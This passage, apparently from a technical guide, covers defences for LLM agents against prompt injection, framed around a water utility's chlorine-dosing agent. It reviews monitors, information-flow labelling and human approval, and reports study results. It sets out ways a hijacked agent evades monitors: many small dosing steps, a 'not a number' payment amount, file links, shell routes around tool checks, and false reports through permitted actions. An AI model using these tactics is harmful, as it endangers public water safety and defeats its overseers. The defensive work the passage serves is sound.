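LAST_HOUR = total size of all target changes in the past 60 minutes

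REFUSE unless NEW is between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L
REFUSE unless LAST_HOUR + STEP is at most 0.1 mg/L
REFUSE unless the work order is open, covers dosing at this plant,
              and carries a person's approval
REFUSE if a value is missing or a check does not run
ALLOW otherwise
```

The supplier's change from 1.0 to 0.6 is a step of 0.4, so the hourly limit stops it even if the agent has a valid work order.

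A person must approve the work order because the agent can open work orders itself. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could open one and cite it to authorise its own action. Mellafe Zuvic states the general principle that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. This rules out even lists that a model helped to draw up earlier. Since most dosing changes happen at night, the shift supervisor approves one order each evening that covers adjustments until morning. This is practical, but a hijacked agent can cite that order all night, so protection then depends on the numerical limits.

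Those limits don't stop an attacker from making many small changes instead of one large one. The agent can raise the target from 1.0 to 1.1 mg/L, wait an hour, raise it to 1.2, and continue. Each step is 0.1 mg/L, each result is within the range, and the work order is valid, so the monitor allows all ten steps. Within ten hours, the target has doubled from its normal level of 1.0 to 2.0. Five steps in the other direction would lower it from 1.0 to 0.5 before the morning shift arrives.

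The engineers close the gap with a limit on the total change in a day:

```
LAST_DAY = total size of all target changes in the past 24 hours

REFUSE unless LAST_DAY + STEP is at most 0.2 mg/L
```

If the target starts at 1.0, the agent can now move it no further than 0.8 or 1.2 in 24 hours. The utility makes about 40 changes a month, or 1.3 a day, so the new limit doesn't affect most ordinary changes. If the river water changes suddenly and the plant needs more chlorine than the limit allows, a person has to make the change.

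The monitor totals the changes made in the 24 hours before each request. If the total reset at midnight, an attacker could use one day's allowance late in the evening and the next day's soon afterwards, for a change of 0.4 in a few hours. The monitor takes the history of changes from the dosing controller, which also records changes made by people. It handles one request at a time for each plant, because two requests that arrive together could otherwise be checked against the same total and both pass.

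A patient attacker could still reach 0.5 on the third day or 2.0 on the fifth. The limit gives staff days instead of hours to notice, which helps only if somebody compares the target with its normal value at least once a day.

Payments have the same problem. A $500 cap on each refund does not limit the total, but adding a limit of ten calls caps it at $5,000 (invented figures). For any rule that checks each call separately, the designer should work out the worst result of repeating the largest permitted action as often as the policy allows.

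### What the tests show

Of the monitors that check tool calls, Progent has the most extensive published tests. When Shi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed ordinary tasks at about the same rate as without Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

A language model wrote most of the policies in these tests. It drafted one for each task from the user's request, before the agent had read anything untrusted, and proposed revisions as the agent worked. To keep an attacker from widening the policy through the model, Progent compares each revision with the current policy using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P′* automatically only when:

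*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

A revised policy needs approval if it allows anything the old one refused, as 6% of the revisions did. For the main results, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every such revision, to imitate a careless user. When a person instead reviewed the first policy and each of these revisions, no attack succeeded.

The main results come from AgentDojo's standard attacks. Prompt-based defences had also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues broke them, so Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment in June 2026 with an attack designed for Progent. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step so that the model writing the policy would permit it. The agent and the policy writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the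 adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low figure partly reflects a weak attack. They used only eight user tasks in each of three applications, and in one application no attack succeeded even without a defence. They did not test an attack that used only actions the policy already allowed. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

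*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares four monitors of increasing strictness. The simplest checks only whether a tool is on a list. The next two also check the arguments, one carelessly and one thoroughly. The strictest gives the agent permission for the actions its task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

The first test ran the monitors without a model, using 33 variants of harmful calls that would have worked if a monitor let them through. The second ran two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes for each monitor. With the strictest monitor, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%.

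| Monitor | Harmful variants admitted, no model | Attacks carried out, smaller model | Attacks carried out, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 of 33 | 42% | 67% |
| Careless argument checks | 18 of 33 | 10% | 21% |
| Thorough argument checks | 6 of 33 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the task | 1 of 33 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The careless check admitted three times as many harmful variants as the thorough one, but the two did equally well in runs with real models. The attacks in those runs did not disguise the arguments, so they never exposed the checks' flaws. An operator who tests a monitor only with ordinary attacks could easily conclude that the careless version is good enough.

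With no attack under way, the smaller model completed 71% of its tasks with the strictest monitor and 50% with no defence. It often made unauthorised calls, which the monitor stopped. The larger model completed 99% either way. A good policy can therefore be enforced with little or no reduction in task completion, at least on 13 short tasks.

Those tasks are also the study's main limitation. The researchers wrote them, the attacks were static, and neither model is close to the current frontier. The strictest monitor permitted exactly the actions that the test counted as authorised, so part of its success comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. A real operator has no such list to work from when writing the policy.

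The paper's other results, including those on human reviewers and on an attacker who fully controls the model, deserve less weight because they come from simulation, with a program in place of the model. In the simulation, an attacker with full control caused no severe harm when the strictest monitor had all its rules. When each rule was present only 80% of the time, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the increase is plausible because a monitor can't enforce missing rules.

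### How monitors fail, and the traces they leave

The most basic failure is an action that bypasses the monitor. Li, Huang and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents attach access checks to individual tools. When the file tool blocked a write to a protected file, the agent could still write to it through the command line. Progent also leaves a gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because it cannot cover tools built into the agent.

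An action that bypasses the monitor leaves no entry in its log, so the utility compares that log with the dosing controller's own history every hour. Any change that matches neither an allowed call nor an entry from the control-room panel means that there is a way around the monitor. A refused call followed by the same effect through another tool points to the same fault. Both checks depend on records that the agent cannot edit, whereas Li, Huang and colleagues found that coding agents write their own audit logs.

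Careless argument checks let through harmful calls that come in a form the programmer didn't expect. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was above the ceiling. But any size comparison with the special value "not a number" is false, so a payment with that value as its amount passed the check. Mellafe Zuvic found the flaw with a set of 48 deliberately awkward calls and changed the check to require an amount within the range. The chlorine rule uses "refuse unless" for the same reason.

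File names cause similar trouble, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. In tests of Leong's monitor, agents made 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted area, 34 of them through such links. A check that only read the text of the path would have allowed those 34. The monitor worked out where each link led and blocked them all. In a log, this kind of fault often appears as a run of refused calls that differ only slightly, followed by one the monitor allowed. It can also appear as a difference between the approved value and the value the monitor later reads back from the equipment, so the log should record both.

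Policies written by a model can allow too much or too little. In most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB, the model had permitted malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. A policy that widens soon after the agent has read outside text is a warning sign, especially if the new permission concerns a tool that similar tasks have never used. The log must therefore record every version of the policy, what prompted each change, and who approved it.

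A policy that is too narrow makes the monitor refuse legitimate work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on 60 longer tasks in which the agent discovers some necessary steps only as it works. With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when no attack was present from 53.3% to 6.7%. The model that wrote the policies had to cover more than 30 tools, and its errors accumulated until the policies blocked almost everything useful. The low attack success rate in this test is therefore weak evidence that Progent can distinguish attacks from legitimate work.

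Excessive refusals are easy to find in a log because they occur on quiet days, repeat the same reason across many tasks, and end with an employee doing the job by hand. They are a security problem because frustrated staff will ask for broader permissions or find a way around the monitor. The fallback design covers what the agent should do after a refusal and when repeated refusals should stop it.

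These results favour human-written policies for the utility. An operations agent has a handful of tools, the most dangerous of which take a number and the name of a piece of equipment, whereas a general office assistant may face too many different requests for anyone to prepare a policy for each. Aljumaily and colleagues also consider industrial control the setting where fixed rules are most practical. They recommend numerical limits and a restriction to named equipment, but have not tried this in a working plant.

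The hardest failure to detect is a harmful action that the policy permits. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with real models, fourteen attacks got past the strictest monitor, two with the smaller model and twelve with the larger, and all of them were on the same task. The agent had permission to write a pressure report, and the attacker made it write a false one. The paper rates this as low severity because it scores the tool rather than the content, which would be a mistake in a control room.

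Leong found the same limit with file deletions. When a request came through a trusted channel with a valid permission, the agent deleted files within the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials, and the monitor had no basis for blocking the deletions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that if a monitor ignores the content of messages, any authorised outlet that an outsider can observe can leak any secret. For example, the utility's agent is allowed to e-mail suppliers about deliveries, and a rule that checks only the recipient would let it include the control-room telephone list.

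Every log entry for such an action shows a valid permission, a satisfied rule and a decision to allow. Reviewers can detect the action only from patterns across entries or from outside evidence. Repeated maximum steps in one direction are suspicious even if each step is allowed, and so are daily totals that repeatedly fall just below the limit. Reviewers can detect a false report by comparing it with the sensor readings.

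In many of these cases, the check lacks information about where a value came from. A target of 1.1 mg/L may be the agent's response to a sensor reading or a number from a supplier's e-mail, and the chlorine rule does not distinguish between them. Progent also checks tool names and arguments without tracing their origin, whereas systems such as CaMeL and FIDES track origin and use it to decide whether to allow a call.

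## Limiting what untrusted text can influence

The utility's monitor would allow a chlorine target of 1.1 mg/L whether the number came from a sensor or from a supplier's e-mail, because its rule checks only the action. Several published designs also check the source. They label each piece of data with its origin and use the label to decide what the data may influence.

### Biba's rule

The underlying rule is that whoever has read low-trust data may not authorise a high-trust action. It comes from Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which dealt with computers that hold data of differing reliability. Narisetty and colleagues break the rule into two parts. A program that reads data below its own trust level drops to that level, and a program may not change anything above its level.

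The utility's agent starts the morning at a high level because its context holds only the standing instructions and the supervisor's request. When the software adds the first supplier message, the agent drops to the supplier's level and loses the right to change the chlorine target. Nobody has to judge whether the message is hostile. The agent can regain the higher level only through endorsement, in which a trusted person or mechanism vouches for the data.

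The rule would stop most useful work if applied literally to an agent with a single context. The utility wants a supplier's e-mail to lead to a work order, but after reading the e-mail, the agent could no longer open any order that counted as a high-trust action. The designs below keep the useful influence and block the rest in different ways. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of the principle they share: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

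### Separating reading from acting

The simplest design uses two agents. One reads the supplier e-mail and has no tools that change anything. The other can restart servers and adjust dosing but has no access to the mailbox.

This works only if the agents do not exchange free text. Google's Gemini had separate agents for the calendar and the home, but the attacker's event title still passed from one to the other. The reading agent should therefore return only values that cannot hold an instruction, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list, and ordinary software should check their format. At the utility, the reading agent could return an order number and a new delivery date. An attacker could falsify the date, but the answer has no field for a chlorine target.

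Some tasks need free text, such as a summary or the body of an e-mail. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to handle this text without letting the model that takes actions read it. A privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted text, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. A conventional program called the controller sits between them and stores the untrusted text in named variables.

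If a user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the controller fetches the message and stores it as variable 1. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize variable 1, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as variable 2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display variable 2, without having received either text. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes software harder to build and use, and because a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the protection.

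*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind later found in the design itself. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but it relies on the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address and the assistant sends the document there, even though it took only the steps the user asked for.

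### Six patterns and what each leaves open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current kinds of language models. They advise designers to give up some generality and describe six patterns for doing so. The last column shows what an attacker can still influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
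| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if the attacker can write in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
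| Dual model | The acting model handles untrusted text only through variables | Falsify a value that the acting model passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query itself |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that looks for this month's invoices, using a separate model to read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by submitting a real one. A useful standard for any of the patterns is whether hostile text can achieve only what its author could already do openly. If so, the remaining risk is an ordinary business risk.

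### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list who may read it. When software or a model combines *x* and *y* into *z*, the labels combine as well:

- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted;
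- *readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*, so only people allowed to read both may read the result.

The model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can be sure which parts influenced the output. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software checks it against two policies. A consequential action requires a trusted context and trusted values, and a message may go only to people on its list of permitted readers. The second policy would keep the control-room telephone list out of an e-mail to a supplier.

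FIDES takes its hidden variables from the dual-model pattern but hides a tool result only if the result would lower the context's label. The planning model can learn a little about hidden text by asking a quarantined model a question whose answer must have a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a policy may let that bit lead to an action that free text could not.

For example, the utility's planning model could get a yes-or-no answer on whether any supplier message reports a delay, and open a work order if the answer is yes. An attacker can force a "yes" and cause a wasted visit. Multiple answers can give an attacker more influence. A choice among *n* options carries up to log₂ *n* bits, so 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases. A designer should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

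Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A basic agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES carried out none. The same checks without hidden variables also stopped every attack, so the variables mainly help the agent complete its assigned tasks. In the simulated office, the basic agent completed 75% of its tasks without checks and 37% with them, while FIDES completed 59%.

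In the travel tasks, FIDES scored 41%, compared with 73% for the basic agent with checks, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES scored 68%. The tests used fixed attacks and left out the restricted answers, so they provide little evidence of how well a stream of one-bit answers would withstand attack.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to close the gap in the dual-model pattern. It settles the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program written in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

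Suppose the utility's supervisor asks the agent to e-mail the pump supplier the delivery date agreed in ticket 482 (an invented request). The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket, and writes:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(482)
date    = ask_quarantined_model("Which delivery date was agreed?",
                                ticket, answer_type=DATE)
address = supplier_register("dosing pumps")
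send_email(to=address, subject="Delivery date",
           body="Agreed delivery date: " + date)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the ticket and labels it. Staff and contractors can write to the ticket, and staff and the pump supplier can read it.
2. It gives the ticket to the quarantined model, which has no tools. It accepts only a date as the answer and labels the date as derived from the ticket.
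3. It looks up the address in the supplier register. Only the purchasing department can edit the register, so the address is trusted.
4. Before sending, it applies the policy for e-mail. The recipient's address must come from a trusted source, and the recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. Both conditions hold, so the e-mail goes out.

Suppose an attacker has taken over a contractor's account and added a false service notice to the ticket, with a request to lower the chlorine target. The notice may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot call a tool, and the program has no line that changes dosing. The attacker can still make the model return a wrong date. If the privileged model had written a program that took the recipient's address from the ticket, the address would carry an untrusted label, and the interpreter would block the e-mail or hold it for the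 supervisor's approval.

If a program contains conditions, untrusted data may decide which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. An attacker cannot add a branch but may be able to choose one, so every branch has to be acceptable even if an attacker picks it.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the limits it assumes. Narisetty and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For routine requests, that is a reasonable overhead for a defence that does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

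### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The 77% depends heavily on the kind of task tested. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Every task in AgentDyn, where Progent blocked most useful work, requires such a change and includes an outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first.

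CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models tested, including GPT-4o, which completed about half of them without a defence. No attack succeeded either, but this is unremarkable because the agent finished no tasks. CaMeL's program did not include steps that only became apparent later, such as fetching a one-time code from the mailbox. The researchers had also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the result does not show what CaMeL could do if a person could approve a revised plan.

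Wang and colleagues found the same weakness more widely when they tested eight defences on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Many defences had looked good on earlier benchmarks because they kept outside content away from the model, which did little harm when the task didn't need that content.

Stronger models complete more of the tasks that would otherwise be lost under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model writes better programs, but it still cannot write code for a fault that nobody has diagnosed yet. CaMeL is therefore likely to suit the utility's routine correspondence much better than its repair work.

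### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator and the database agent treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

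They also proved that this problem affects any such hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data and agents may use the result of one call in the next. At least one user request will then let the data control an agent's plan. Their remedy splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of labelled variables, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read.

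On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the remedy. The remedy reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points. The attacks were weak by current standards, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unaided, but every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used this route.

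### Where labels fail

An outsider may learn a secret from what an agent does, even if no message contains it. If the utility's agent e-mails a supplier only when a pump has failed, even a blank e-mail reveals the failure. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system, one of which used errors that the attacker could trigger. FIDES has a similar gap. Costa and colleagues explain that closing it would mean forbidding an agent that has read a secret from taking almost any action that outsiders can observe. For a water utility, the slow disclosure of secrets in this way is usually a smaller worry than a wrong command.

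Mistaken labels are more serious, because every later check relies on them. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A utility should instead treat it as untrusted, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Labels can also be wrong in less obvious ways. In one FIDES test, a user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw an unusually large amount and changed the password, which the policy allowed because amounts were labeled as trusted. At a real bank, anyone who sends the customer money chooses the amount, so that label would be wrong.

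The same mistake can occur with tool lists. *APEX* (2026) reports a new test of CaMeL in which the tools offered to the agent included the attacker's own, and 13.8% of attacks succeeded. It does not analyse these failures, but they probably occurred because CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted text when it plans.

As Willison warned in 2023, users can accidentally defeat the labels by pasting text into a request, because that text goes straight to the privileged model. As a precaution, the software can provide a separate field for pasted material, label the material as untrusted and store it in a variable. This only works if staff use the field, and a supervisor in a hurry may still paste text into the request itself.

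### Outside text that properly decides the next step

Some tasks require outside text to influence what the agent does. If the supervisor asks the agent to read the supplier's mail and arrange whatever the deliveries need, the agent has to act on the contents of an e-mail. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

*APEX* is less rigid than CaMeL. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the system turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the sources that may determine each action's details. The contract leaves the order of the steps to the agent. At the utility, a contract might allow a work order whose date comes from a supplier's message. Before each action, the system checks whether the contract and the record of earlier calls justify it. The system also plants unique marker values in places from which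 no permitted path leads to an action. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the request did not authorise, and the system stops the call.

In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no attack succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.6% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 88.7% without a defence. Three adaptive attacks also failed, although each was tested on only part of a benchmark. However, a model drafts the contract and decides which of several permitted values fits it. Software limits that choice, but *APEX*'s guarantee assumes that the model chooses correctly.

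The contract cannot cover a request like "execute the TODOs in this email", because nobody knows in advance what instructions the email will contain. *APEX* concludes that such tasks need explicit limits on who may supply instructions and which actions those instructions may authorise, and that the user must approve any change to those limits. The utility would replace "do what the service notice requires" with "notices from this supplier may open work orders for dosing pumps". A notice with instructions to change the chlorine target would then exceed the supplier's authority, even if it looked genuine.

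A person can also endorse the text, so that the agent treats it as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent can ask the user for this endorsement. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, the extended agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. But endorsement makes the agent trust the entire text, including anything hidden in it, so the person has to see exactly what the model will receive.

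Neither approach prevents harm from permitted actions. If the user authorises a reply based on an e-mail thread that the attacker wrote, the attacker can determine the reply's content.

### Alarms that may be false

Control rooms have a version of this problem that better labels cannot solve. Suppose the analyser that measures chlorine in the water leaving the plant shows 0.3 mg/L (an invented figure, like the others below). Someone must respond quickly if the reading is correct, but raising the dose will put too much chlorine in the water if it is wrong.

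Under Biba's rule, marking the analyser as untrusted would prevent the agent from changing the dose based on its readings, so a real loss of chlorine would go uncorrected. Marking it as trusted would let a broken or tampered instrument control the dosing. A label can record which analyser a reading came from, but not whether the reading is correct. Aljumaily and colleagues reach the related conclusion that further checking of arguments cannot reduce false content in permitted actions.

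Labels are still useful here because software can use them to pass the reading, its unit, its time and the analyser's identity to the dosing agent, while withholding any free text that came with the alarm. The alarm can then report a low level without carrying instructions on how to respond. This blocks the route Pasquini and colleagues used when they planted false explanations in error logs.

The software needs other evidence to decide whether the reading is true. With three analysers, it can use the middle reading, the median. If the readings are 1.02, 0.98 and 0.30 mg/L, the median is 0.98, whereas the average is 0.77 and would suggest a problem with the water. A single false reading, however extreme, cannot move the median outside the range of the other two. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that the step that combines answers in map-reduce should tolerate tampering with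 any one answer.

The analysers also have to be independent. If each gives a false low reading in one hour out of 1,000, any given two would do so in the same hour by chance only about once in a million hours. But if all three draw water from one sampling pipe, a blockage can make all their readings wrong at once, and if they report through one network device, an intruder on that device can falsify all three readings.

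A different kind of measurement is a stronger check. If the dosing equipment feeds 500 grams of chlorine an hour into 500 cubic metres of water, the dose is 1 gram per cubic metre, or 1.0 mg/L. A reading of 0.3 mg/L then means either the water is using up an unusual amount of chlorine or one of the instruments is wrong. The calculation does not show which, so staff have good reason to test a sample by hand before changing the dose.

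A digital signature makes the label more reliable by showing which device or organisation sent the data and that nobody altered it on the way. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address in a similar way. This would stop an impostor, but the message in the original attack would have passed because it came from the supplier's real account. Similarly, an analyser with a dirty probe will send wrong readings with a valid signature.

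Agreement between independent measurements can serve as the endorsement that Biba's rule requires. Ordinary software compares the readings and, if they agree, lets the dosing agent act on them within the monitor's limits. If they disagree or only one is available, the alarm can still trigger responses that would be harmless if it were false, such as a hand sample, a work order or a call to the operator on duty.

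### Choosing a design

An operator first needs to know how far the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks this way and found that the content affected the next step in 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. An operator can sort a month of real requests the same way. The utility's examples below are invented.

| What the task needs from outside text | Example at the utility | Suitable design |
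|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restart a server that the supervisor names | Action selector |
| A value for a known step | Send a supplier the date agreed in a ticket | CaMeL |
| A small fact that decides the next step | Open a work order if a supplier reports a delay | FIDES with restricted answers |
| Discoveries that change the plan | Find out why a server keeps failing | An agent that can read and propose but not act |
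| Instructions | Carry out a supplier's service notice | Fixed limits on the sender and the actions, or endorsement by a person |

Within that design, the acceptable amount of outside influence depends on the severity of the possible harm. A yes-or-no answer from a supplier's e-mail may open a work order, because the worst result is a wasted visit. A contractor's ticket may select a server to restart, but only from a list that leaves out the server carrying the alarms. Outside text should not affect the chlorine target at all, because even a single bit is enough to choose between raising and lowering it.

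The utility therefore splits its operations agent into two parts with separate contexts. One part reads mail and tickets and can open work orders and send e-mail. The other receives only readings that the software has confirmed and proposes changes to the chlorine target. The supplier's message no longer reaches any model that can propose a dosing change. The monitor stays in place behind both parts because a model can make mistakes even without an attack.

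The split also shows that the dosing job involves little language. It takes in a few numbers and puts out one, so a conventional controller might do most of it, and the managers should compare a controller with the agent before they build the second part. A person has to decide what to do when the analysers disagree, or when the river changes so much that the plant needs more chlorine than the daily limit allows, because neither the agent nor a controller can settle those cases.

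## Choosing which actions wait for a person

When the utility's monitor escalates a tool call, the call waits until a person approves or refuses it. Human review suits decisions that no rule can settle, such as whether a free-text e-mail is fit to send. But each review takes the attention of someone who has other work, so the utility has to decide which calls are worth escalating.

### Sorting the actions

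The source-to-action table already lists each tool's worst effect and whether staff can undo it. Actions that do little harm and that staff can undo should run at once, with a sample checked later. Actions that could do serious harm, or that nobody can undo, should wait for approval. If the job never needs an action, the monitor should refuse it without asking anyone.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring a person's approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data outside the network or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed them. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want agreement from several agents as well as a person's approval. Agreement among agents adds little protection against injection if they share a model and read the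 same text, because one message could mislead them all.

The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify the attacker's action as routine.

Requiring approval for every action a designer is unsure about may not prevent overreach, because people may approve actions that go beyond the task. Yan (2026) tested something similar in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the out-of-task actions. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved 67% of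 the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

A user might have wanted some of these actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, so not every approval was a mistake. But "ask" mostly postponed the decision, and people were no stricter when the request came. Designers should use "allow" or "refuse" when either can settle the case.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is relying on an agent that may have been hijacked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It makes sense to withhold those explanations from a human reviewer too.

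An approval prompt needs to show more than the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed decision.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half about harmful requests. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent by themselves. For example, one was to send an approved auditor a file that an earlier step had filled with data the user wanted to keep private.

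| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

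Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. With just 20 users per screen, the uncertainty is large, and the last step, which only reorganised the facts, may have had no effect on harmful approvals. People using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Real reviewers would see far fewer harmful requests, which makes it harder to stay alert.

The utility's monitor builds its screen from its own records. In this invented case, a hijacked agent tries to send a supplier the control-room telephone list:

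```
SUPERVISOR ASKED   Tell the pump supplier when we can take delivery
ACTION             E-mail the pump supplier, attaching contacts.csv
FILE BUILT FROM    Control-room telephone list
READ BEFOREHAND    Supplier e-mail, received 02:14 (outside text)
```

The operator can open each record to check it, and the screen marks any that are missing. An approval covers only the call on the screen. If the agent then changes the recipient or the file, the monitor treats the changed call as a new request.

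### Why approval needs a limit

A hijacked agent can ask again after a refusal, so the formula for repeated attempts also applies to reviewers. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one of *n* harmful requests is *1 − 0.9ⁿ*, or 19% for two requests and 65% for ten. With the 75.8% catch rate of the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the figures would be 43% and 94%. Real decisions are not fully independent. A reviewer may recognise a request they have already refused, but the agent can also reword it or present it as a correction.

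The monitor should therefore allow a fixed number of approval requests per task and automatically refuse any more. The count must be kept outside the model. A limit per task is not enough if each incoming e-mail can start a new task, so the utility also needs a limit per shift.

Anthropic uses a related limit in Claude Code. After the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This catches an agent that keeps attempting actions the reviewer refuses. When the reviewer is already a person, reaching the limit has to result in refusal instead.

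### A simulation of the reviewer

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated approval with and without a monitor. They assumed the reviewer's behaviour rather than observing people. The reviewer's baseline catch rate is 90%. It falls as ordinary tasks produce more requests, and each earlier attempt or request lowers it by a further 7% of its current value. At 0.57 requests per ordinary task, their formula gives a catch rate of about 75% for the first harmful request and 36% for the eleventh.

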